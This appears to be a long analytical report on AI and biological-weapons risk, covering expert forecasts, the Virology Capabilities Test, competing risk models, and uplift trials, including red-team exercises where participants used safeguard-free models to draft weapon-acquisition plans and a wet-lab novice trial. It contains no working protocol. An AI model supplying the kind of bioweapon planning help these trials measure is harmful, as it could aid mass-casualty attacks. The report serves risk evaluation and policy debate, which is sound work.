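The survey required the LLM to match the best of five teams, a higher standard than beating individual virologists. Team members can cover for gaps in one another's knowledge, and picking the best team raises the standard again. An LLM exactly as good as each of the five teams would have only a one-in-six chance of coming first. After seeing how strongly the scenario affected the forecasts, Williams and colleagues worked with SecureBio to measure how human teams performed, and found that o3 had already reached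 the level of the top team. Five teams are a small sample, though, and a different set might have included a stronger one.

OpenAI and Google have since published results in which their leading models score far above expert virologists on the VCT. The evidence from other tests of laboratory problem-solving is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that some models were better at troubleshooting than people with doctorates. But in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, below the expert baseline of 54%. The VCT results therefore don't establish that AI now surpasses experts at every kind of laboratory advice.

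### A result that came five years early

Participants also estimated when AI would reach each capability. Most experts thought this would probably happen between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected an LLM to match the top team on the VCT only after 2030. The survey closed in February 2025, and o3 reached that level in April. OpenAI had announced the model in December 2024, while participants were still answering.

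The forecasters may have misjudged how well the human teams would do, as well as the pace of AI. Williams and colleagues measured the teams only after the survey, so participants had to guess the teams' score as well as the LLM's. Someone who expected the best virologists to answer nearly every question correctly would have given a late date even with an accurate idea of how good LLMs were. The error still resembles the underestimates of AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

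Williams and colleagues think AI had probably also reached a second capability by then, strong performance on the long-form questions about biological threats. Both capabilities were measured by written tests, so they give little reason to think the forecasts were equally wrong about results that depend on people's laboratory work, where factors other than an LLM's knowledge can also limit success.

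People who made their forecasts after seeing o3's score expected faster progress. *AI and biological risk* estimated that AI would become able to help novices acquire and use biological weapons in late 2025, while the survey's participants had placed most of the capabilities they were asked about at least four years later. This is only one analysis, but it shows how quickly expectations could change once the test result was known.

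An LLM met the condition almost a year before the deadline, so the experts' own answers, taken at face value, imply that 1.5% should replace the headline estimate of 0.3%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after August 2025, months after o3's result, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The later panel had a different mix of participants, so its estimate does not show that anyone changed their mind. However, the later survey also defined the event more broadly, which makes it harder to explain why the estimate was no higher.

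## Three views of what the estimates mean

Specialists draw different conclusions from figures such as 0.3% and 1.5%. Some believe AI could make a human-caused epidemic several times more likely. Others expect little change, because they think most would-be attackers lack things an LLM cannot give them. A third group doubts that anyone can estimate such a probability well enough for governments to act on it. Few of them set out their case as a list of premises, but listing the premises makes it easier to see where they disagree.

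### AI raises the risk several-fold

Righetti gives the most detailed version of this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Attacks meant to cause an epidemic are very rare mainly because making a dangerous virus is difficult and few people have the skill.
2. Future AI systems could teach that skill by acting as a "lab coach" that explains methods and helps when experiments fail. They could also help with planning.
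3. So many people have some scientific training that even a small share of them is a large number.
4. A tiny fraction of the people who gained the skill might use it to attack, so the yearly risk would rise several-fold from a low starting point.

Much of the increase comes from the size of the population. Righetti counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in wet-lab biology and thinks roughly 20% of them, or 30,000 people, could make a virus in a laboratory. Another 20 million or so have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Raising their success rate by ten percentage points would add two million people who could make one.

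After allowing for people the authorities would catch or stop, Righetti estimates that the number able to do the work would grow from about 89,000 to 981,000, and that the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The risk would grow sevenfold while the number of capable people grew elevenfold, because most of the newcomers would not be specialist biologists and Righetti thinks they would be less likely to try. The experts and superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates that implied a sixfold rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

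The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* estimated a similar, fivefold increase. But the median doesn't show the experts' reasoning, so it is unclear how many of them would accept all of Righetti's premises.

Righetti's estimates concern future systems. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models already add to the danger. They think people can put most of what matters for technical success into words, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also asked three 2024 models about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

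Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. The conversations show what the models could explain, but not whether a beginner could have followed the advice. The bomb-maker is a single successful case, and chemicals behave more predictably than living organisms. A fair test would also count the people who tried something similar and failed.

Critics of this argument mostly accept that skill is scarce, but they reject the premise that AI can spread it. They believe people learn laboratory work by doing it, usually alongside someone who already knows how.

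### AI changes the risk little

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, is a leading critic. In an interview with Righetti for Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she agreed that knowledge is the main obstacle, ahead of materials and equipment, but she disagrees about whether AI can supply it. The first three premises below are hers, from *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, and the last comes from an anonymous expert whom Franz and Alexanian interviewed for 80,000 Hours.

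1. Written instructions, however detailed, leave out much of what makes an experiment work, and users must adapt them to their own laboratory.
2. Some of the missing knowledge belongs to teams and organisations, so no individual can have all of it.
3. A harmful organism is not yet a weapon. Turning it into one takes several more stages, each with its own skills, and someone has to make the stages fit together.
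4. Most states and terrorist groups do not want biological weapons, because the weapons work badly and do not serve their purposes.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports the first premise with the history of a Soviet factory that took five years to produce an anthrax weapon despite having full instructions and samples. She thinks an LLM that helps with troubleshooting would not solve this problem, because a beginner cannot tell when its advice is wrong. Secrecy makes learning even harder because covert programmes tend to organise work in ways that stop people sharing what they know.

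She also thinks the current alarm repeats an old mistake. Since the 1980s, officials and analysts have said that one technology after another would let untrained people make biological weapons. She traces this belief partly to nuclear weapons, where the hardest part is getting the material. Biological materials and equipment have many civilian uses and are easier to buy, so people assume the weapons must be easy to make.

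In the interview, she recalled asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could produce an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to describe the whole process, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know. Eventually he admitted that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way. Forecasters who give a quick overall answer may make the same mistake, in which case their estimates are too high.

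However, veterans of weapons programmes may also have reasons to overstate the difficulty. Another expert in Franz and Alexanian complained about a book based on interviews with Soviet weapons scientists, who would naturally "exaggerate their craft". This expert believed that small groups could manage without tacit knowledge, and probably already could decades ago.

Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University shares Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubts about assessments that concentrate on technology. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Vogel (2013) examined cases such as the mobile weapons laboratories that US intelligence wrongly believed Iraq had, and argued that social and political factors had shaped American assessments. In a more recent essay, *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel accepted that AI could become a concern for weapons development but wrote that this possibility "remains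 distant". Most of that essay is about using AI to detect weapons programmes, so it gives little argument for this claim. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) make a broader complaint in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, that nightmare scenarios have too much influence on policy towards unconventional weapons.

People who expect a several-fold increase think written advice can replace experience, at least when it responds to the user's own problems. They can also question the comparison with state programmes. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, and the governments that developed it wanted a reliable weapon, whereas the forecasts are about epidemics, including ones that start by accident. Righetti's model also already accounts for how rare the motive is, since it assumes that fewer than one in a million capable people would try in any year.

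### Remaining obstacles and relative risk

Many of the sceptics' points concern stages that AI would not make easier. These obstacles lower the risk, but they do not necessarily change the factor by which AI multiplies it. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at each of three independent steps, which gives a 0.1% chance overall. If AI raises the chance at one step to 50%, the overall chance becomes 0.5%, five times as high. Adding a fourth step that 1% of attackers complete, with or without AI, reduces the two figures to 0.001% and 0.005%, but the second is still five times the first.

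A sceptic who only points out that other barriers remain could accept a fivefold increase in the risk and still think it negligible. Showing that AI barely changes the risk even in relative terms requires a stronger claim, such as that AI gives little real help at any step, or that the people it helps would fail at the remaining steps far more often than today's experts do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes both claims.

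Many of Righetti's interviewees likewise said that no single technical step blocks every attempt, and compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. If AI weakened several barriers at once, the effects would multiply. In the example above, raising the chance of success at each of the three original steps to 50% would increase the overall chance from 0.1% to 12.5%.

### How thin the evidence was, and what has appeared since

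In 2024 sceptics could also point out that nobody had shown a clear effect. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public research and listed four studies of whether LLMs help people plan a biological attack or gather information for one.

The earliest study had only nine to twelve participants, all students without scientific training, and no comparison group that used just the internet, so it could not measure uplift. The policy institute RAND included such a group among its 45 participants and found that teams with an LLM did not write significantly better plans. OpenAI tested 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but did not give the number of participants or say clearly whether the difference could have been due to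 chance.

None of these studies tested whether anyone could do the physical work, and they were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The review supports the conclusion that nobody had demonstrated a danger, which is weaker than saying there was none. Peppin and colleagues themselves called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and said that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

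They also cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials, and took this as a sign that formidable barriers remain. Righetti starts from the same number in modeling the risk, but sees it as a reason for concern because AI could make the group many times larger.

Parts of the review soon became outdated. Peppin and colleagues thought that LLMs without specialised biological data or abilities were unlikely to present a risk, and recommended paying more attention to AI built for biology. The Virology Capabilities Test result for o3, a general-purpose model, came four months later. OpenAI's assessment changed too. In 2024 it had said that its o1 models could not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the models could not replace hands-on skills. In 2025, as Righetti notes, it warned that its models were "on the cusp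 of being able to meaningfully help novices".

The review mainly called for research on the whole chain from intention to release. Righetti's model covers that chain, although many of its inputs are expert judgements. Researchers have also run a laboratory trial with novices, which addresses the lack of evidence on physical work. After seeing its results, most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues slightly lowered their estimates of the risk, so the newer evidence is mixed.

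### The numbers cannot support decisions

A different group of critics objects to the estimates whether they are high or low. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the fullest case. Kapoor is also a co-author of the review by Peppin and colleagues. Their subject is human extinction caused by AI, but most of their premises could also apply to a biological catastrophe:

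1. There are no past cases to count, and no tested theory from which anyone could calculate the probability.
2. Forecasts are therefore personal judgements, and they differ by orders of magnitude.
3. A good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can judge very rare events, and no outcome will settle the matter in time.
4. Governments owe the public a justification for policies that restrict people's freedom, and a number that nobody can justify does not provide one.

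Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of AI risk to be guesses, unlike estimates of asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them to large ones well enough to extrapolate. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the 2022 tournament, a fairly worried AI expert's probability of extinction was at least a hundred times that of a fairly unworried superforecaster. Averaging such answers doesn't help if most of the forecasters share a bias.

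The objection is older than LLMs. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a study by scientists who advise the US government, considered whether models could predict catastrophic terrorist attacks. It concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of an event that has never happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". Terrorism is harder to predict than earthquakes because attackers can change their plans in response to defences.

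According to Righetti, Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in biological weapons, warned in 2011 that cognitive biases can also affect forecasts of terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For example, a vivid scenario may seem more likely simply because it is easy to imagine, while the lack of a past attack may make people complacent. Koblentz wanted better assessments and did not argue for abandoning them.

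Righetti's own results are very uncertain. The 90% range for the yearly risk is 0.02% to 1.4% without the advance in AI, and about 0.15% to 13% with it. The top of the first range is above the central estimate of 1% in the AI scenario. But the ranges overlap partly because the same unknowns, such as how many people would try, affect both. Someone can therefore be very unsure of each probability and still be fairly confident that one is several times the other.

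Supporters of forecasting mainly argue that unreliable forecasts can still be usable. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the 2022 tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe because nothing better is likely to exist, though it accepts that the forecasts may be wrong. Righetti argues that governments and companies will have to decide under uncertainty anyway, and that a model with explicit numbers lets critics see which assumptions matter and change them. A government that does nothing because the probability is unknown is also making a judgement about the risk.

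The critics' positions are partly compatible with this reply. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using forecasts in public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies. JASON approved of cautious extrapolation from small events to large ones, and found that the size of the September 11 attacks was not wildly out of line with earlier terrorism. It doubted that there had been enough small bioterrorist attacks to extrapolate from, but recommended breaking large problems into smaller pieces that researchers can test. This is easier for a biological attack than for extinction caused by AI. For example, a trial can measure whether an LLM helps a novice in a laboratory, though not how many people would want to start an epidemic.

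### The questions that divide them

The three positions depend on different answers to these questions:

- How much laboratory skill can a beginner get from an AI system, and how much comes only from practice or from other people?
- When an AI system does better on written tests, do the people who use it also do better in the laboratory?
- Would one person or a small group face the same problems of organisation that held back state weapons programmes?
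- How many people would try to cause an epidemic in a given year, and would those who gained the skill from AI be as likely to try as those who already have it?
- If someone did release a dangerous organism, how often would it spread far enough to kill 100,000 people?
- Are people who forecast ordinary events accurately also better at judging very rare ones, and could anyone tell if they were?

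## Whether AI advice can replace laboratory experience

Arguments about whether an AI system could teach a beginner to make a virus are usually about tacit knowledge, but people use the term for several different things. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, call it an umbrella term for whatever know-how an experiment requires. It covers technical details that nobody has written down, manual skill gained through practice, and the judgement to decide what to do when an experiment fails. A chatbot could supply many of the unwritten details and some of the judgement, but the user would still have to practise to gain the manual skill.

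### What a chatbot could supply

Unwritten details include the small changes to a published method that everyone in a laboratory makes and nobody thinks to mention. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of this kind of knowledge. Some questions are meant to be so obscure that an outsider would have to track down whoever wrote the relevant papers. Others are meant to have answers that only people who have tried the procedure know. Every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, which is about the 80th percentile among PhD-level experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

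Righetti reports an argument that such results show the information was never very obscure. An LLM learns from text, so if it can answer a question, somebody probably wrote down either the answer or enough for the model to infer it. The test is also multiple-choice, like the VCT, so the scores may overstate how much information a beginner would get from a model by asking an open question.

LLMs may also be able to describe skills that experts cannot explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a study outside biology, used LLMs to find patterns in experts' decisions and turn them into steps for novices. The method needs a record of what experts did in different situations, and few laboratories keep one detailed enough to show why a technician discarded one dish and kept another.

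Hand skill is different because a person can understand an instruction and still be unable to follow it. Righetti's examples include micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid), which takes weeks to learn properly according to one account, and judging how hard to press when crushing cells. A chatbot can describe the movement and perhaps spot a mistake in a photograph, but watching someone else do it may help more. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants with and without LLMs rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, a skill that takes weeks to learn will more often delay a determined beginner than stop them.

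It is harder to tell whether AI advice can replace judgement than whether it can replace the other abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests that include images and are based on problems a novice might meet, such as a contaminated culture or a confusing instrument reading. In mid-2025, AI models beat human experts on these tests for the first time. On text-only troubleshooting questions, the best models scored nearly 90% higher than the experts, who scored 44%.

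A beginner in a laboratory, unlike in these tests, first has to notice the problem and then choose what to photograph or describe. The evidence may also be messier. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks using raw experimental data, partly because tests built from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. A model that reads such data well could do some of the interpretation, but it would still depend on what the user gave it.

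### Whether the barrier will last

The argument that laboratory experience will remain necessary rests mainly on history and on how scientists train. The historical examples include the Soviet anthrax factory that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. According to Righetti, the cult gave up on biological agents after several failures and made the nerve agent sarin instead. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed said new students need months to carry out established methods, even with a supervisor. A few thought a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a known virus outside their own speciality.

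Other interviewees thought that most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. They argued that much of the historical evidence comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and that methods have become simpler since then. Commercial kits and devices now do in minutes some jobs that used to take skill and time, and videos and workshops teach techniques that students once had to learn from a colleague. They also said that people vary widely in talent, so the time an average student needs is a poor guide to what the quickest learners could do.

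These replies weaken the historical cases but do not refute them. Simpler methods remove some opportunities for error, but a beginner still has to choose the right method and connect its steps. The students' experience is better evidence that the work takes time than that beginners cannot learn it. A 2018 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that a single person with fairly common laboratory skills could produce a known virus. Righetti adopts the review's overall judgement that the work is hard but not out of reach for non-experts.

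Jia and colleagues go further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills and that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' inexperience. Their combined laboratory experience of about sixty years gives them a good idea of which skills the work requires, though people who mastered basic skills long ago may underestimate how hard those skills are to learn alone.

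### Estimates of laboratory success

Researchers compare these views by estimating a laboratory success rate, the share of people with particular training who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if they tried. The estimates assume that the police do not interfere, and they do not cover whether the virus would cause an epidemic.

Righetti found only one earlier published estimate with explicit numbers. Rose and colleagues (2024), in a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, asked twelve experts, who gave novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled people a 55–75% chance. The range for novices is consistent with very different numbers of capable people. Among 20 million science graduates, a rate of 0.1% would mean 20,000 capable people and a rate of 5% a million.

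Righetti derived a second set of estimates from the 2025 survey, and a third from error rates in other technical work, such as surgery. The table compares them with Righetti's final rates and gives 90% ranges in brackets.

| Source | Biology PhDs | Science graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | 55–75% (highly skilled people) | 0–5% (novices) |
| 2025 survey, as combined by Righetti | About 11% | About 1% |
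| Error rates in other fields | About 13% | About 0.02% |
| Righetti's overall judgement | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) |

The survey's 11% for PhDs and the 55–75% from Rose and colleagues are less contradictory than they look. The 11% estimate accounts for people who would give up after a few months, and it covers everyone with a doctorate in laboratory biology, not only the highly skilled.

The error-rate method shows why estimates for novices vary so much. If a procedure has fourteen difficult steps and a worker has a 3% chance of a mistake at each, the chance of completing them all is 0.97¹⁴, or about 65%. For a beginner with a 20% chance of a mistake at each step, it is about 4%, and advice that halved the beginner's error rate would raise it to about 23%. However, this calculation tends to give success rates that are too low, because people can repeat a failed step, and someone who has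 done ten steps well is probably better than average at the eleventh.

### Why the first few months matter

The survey's participants also estimated the chance of success after different periods of effort. For science graduates, the median estimate was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. The overall rate is only about 1% because few people would keep going for a year.

The survey's median estimates were that about 35% of would-be attackers would persist for three months, 15% for six, 5% for a year and 1% for two years. Righetti compared these figures with data on diets and gym memberships and with past terrorist plots, whose planners seem to have been somewhat more persistent. Righetti estimates that about half the remaining people drop out each time the required effort doubles. One likely reason is that an attacker who loses patience with biology can turn to an easier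 weapon.

The table combines the two sets of medians for 1,000 hypothetical science graduates who start trying to make a virus. It gives each person the chance of success for the last milestone they reached.

| When they stop | People | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 months | 650 | Close to zero | About 0 |
| Between 3 and 6 months | 200 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Between 6 and 12 months | 100 | 3.5% | 3.5 |
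| After 12 months or more | 50 | At least 7% | At least 3.5 |

The total is about nine successes, close to the 1% that Righetti calculates. Most of these successes come from the 150 people who last at least six months.

AI could not raise the overall success rate much if it helped only the most persistent people. Even if all fifty who lasted a year succeeded, the rate would be about 5.5%. In Righetti's main scenario, AI raises the graduates' rate by ten percentage points, to about 11%, or 110 successes per thousand. That would require success from nearly three-quarters of the people who last six months, or almost a third of those who last three. The current estimate for three months of effort is 0.8%. An AI system would therefore have to make beginners competent within three to six months, which Righetti calls a comparatively high threshold.

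AI might also encourage people to persist, because beginners who see progress have a reason to continue. This alone would add little. If everyone in the example who lasted six months continued for a year, with the same chances of success as now, the total would rise only from about nine to about twelve.

Time is less of an obstacle for biologists who already have laboratory skills. Righetti assumes that the same advance in AI would double the PhDs' success rate, from 20% to 40%. That would add about 30,000 capable people, compared with two million additional science graduates in the same scenario, so the size of the overall increase depends mainly on whether beginners can learn quickly.

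### Tests on written tasks

Later studies of written work, from 2025 and 2026, found larger gains than the four early studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading LLMs with novices who could use only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems and had up to thirteen hours for the longest set.

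Access to LLMs raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without LLMs and 27.7% with them, while expert virologists without LLMs scored 22.2%. Scores were low partly because participants got credit only if they picked out every correct statement from a list.

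Novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had much more time. The comparison also depends on very few people, because the ten participants without a scientific background did the multiple-choice and short written tests. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, worked on longer problems and coding tasks.

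On one of the longer tasks, about designing a virology experiment, LLMs made no measurable difference. Participants scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Everyone had received the published paper describing the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the LLMs' advantage, since nobody had to search for the paper. The organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence. But it fits the idea that LLMs help novices most by finding and assembling existing information.

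On most of the tests, the best LLM working alone scored higher than the novices who used LLMs. Many novices did not know when to accept an answer. They were also overconfident. When novices with LLMs said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without LLMs.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gain when it asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute had checked its marking scheme by trying some AI-written instructions in a real laboratory, so a "feasible" rating reflected more than how well the instructions read. But it did not show that the people who wrote them could carry them out.

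### Plans that experts graded

AI companies have run similar trials with longer, more dangerous assignments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gain from using Claude was large enough to be one reason Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

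In a 2026 trial, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience. They had sixteen hours to write a complete protocol for making a difficult virus whose production method was already published. Graders looked for eighteen critical errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. The twelve biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet.

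The improvement did not produce a workable protocol. The best plan had two critical errors, and all but two of the plans had at least four. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical errors notable. When the company ran the model five times without a human partner, the average was 4.0, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could write by itself.

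Ten more biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological event. The graders judged that no plan was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed, and they found technical gaps in even the best ones. In some cases, a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model developed it in detail without flagging the problem.

Later in 2026, Anthropic asked some of its science fellows, who were not weapons specialists, to use Claude Mythos 5.1 to design a dangerous agent. The plans were only marginally feasible because of significant gaps in the laboratory methods and practical arrangements. The fellows also said they had needed their scientific knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

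General training in biology may be enough for some written work. In another exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists, two of them plant-disease specialists, with people skilled at using LLMs and asked each pair to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best non-specialist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists still noticed subtle problems, including a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed. All five biologists had doctorates, and with only five teams the result is suggestive at most.

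### From paper to the bench

Anthropic warns that a "protocol-to-execution gap" would remain even if a protocol earned a perfect score, because even experts find the virus in its trial difficult to make. Participants spent sixteen hours writing, whereas the forecasters thought a science graduate would have only a 3.5% chance of success even after six months of effort. The graduate would spend most of those months on practice and failed attempts, which the written trials don't include.

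Mistakes in AI advice may also harm a beginner's work more than an expert's. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. In a small laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an expert could help volunteers write another prompt when they got stuck, whereas a person working alone would have to know what to ask.

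Written trials can also understate what AI might do, because they lack the feedback an experiment gives. A critical error in a plan guarantees failure only if nobody corrects it. A user whose culture dies knows that something is wrong, and can describe the result to the model and try again. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices with an LLM could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The extra advice may not have caused their success, since more capable or motivated people may have asked more questions.

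Novices may fail in the laboratory because they get bad advice, rather than because they lack hand skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined transcripts from the trial by Hong and colleagues and found that the LLMs had often given incorrect advice. The models of 2026 gave better advice on the same kind of work. If bad advice caused many of the failures, better models could prevent them even if novices' hand skills didn't improve.

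## A laboratory trial, and how well forecasters predicted it

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting the main steps involved in making a virus. Half could use LLMs and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The LLM users were no more likely than the others to complete all three core tasks. The median forecaster surveyed by Parry and colleagues had expected LLMs to more than double the success rate.

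### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques. The organisers randomly assigned them to the two groups. Without random assignment, a higher success rate among LLM users might only mean that more capable people had chosen to use LLMs.

The LLM group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. One was o3, which had matched the top team of virologists on the VCT a few months earlier. The organisers blocked the internet group from using LLMs, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone took the same four-hour course in using LLMs before learning which group they were in, and nobody could contact another person for advice.

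Participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work. The staff gave them safety training and told them what to produce, but they had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The three core tasks were:

- **Cell culture:** keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations.
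- **Molecular cloning:** joining pieces of DNA into two specified larger molecules.
- **Virus production:** getting cells to make a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

The trial also included a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette, and a final task, measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

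Completing the core tasks falls far short of making a dangerous virus alone. The trial supplied all materials and equipment, and participants did not use the product of one task in the next. The cloning task was simpler than much real cloning work. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the harmless virus is also generally easier to make than influenza.

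### Results by task

Four of the 77 people in the LLM group completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The table gives the results for each task. A ratio above 1 means the LLM group did better.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
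| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement (final task) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the cell culture difference comes close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of LLM users succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the others, a significant difference. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and excluding people who dropped out can make the groups less comparable. LLM users also completed cell culture about six days sooner on average.

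LLMs seemed to help with cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Students usually learn these skills from a mentor, but more than half the internet group succeeded at cell culture with neither a mentor nor an LLM. Cloning involves more planning at a computer, yet it was the only task on which the LLM group did worse. These results do not fit the simple idea that a chatbot helps with thinking but not with handwork.

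Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who produced the virus and also completed the cloning task had completed all three core tasks. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus, and five of them also succeeded at cloning. In the LLM group, 14 produced the virus, but only four of them also succeeded at cloning. LLMs may have helped some less able participants get as far as virus production, but with so few people the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

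### What so few successes can rule out

Only nine people completed all the core tasks. If two more LLM users had done so, their group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it to as much as 2.6 times what it would have been without them.

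Based on pilot simulations, the organisers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks, and they recruited enough people to detect a difference of that size. Far fewer people succeeded, and at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit from LLM access.

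The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the LLM group. The median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the LLM group, and that 15-point increase is well outside the interval. However, the forecast for the LLM group was only 2.25 times the forecast for the internet group, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many additional people would succeed, but the trial can't show that they were wrong about the relative benefit.

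Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' general skill. They estimated that LLMs make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that LLMs help at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

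The combined estimate uses far more successes than the main result. But the researchers chose this analysis after finding that few people had completed the tasks, and five tasks are a small sample for estimating the effect on a typical task. The estimate also covers only one step of a longer process. If LLMs multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, the overall chance of success would be about 2.9 times as high.

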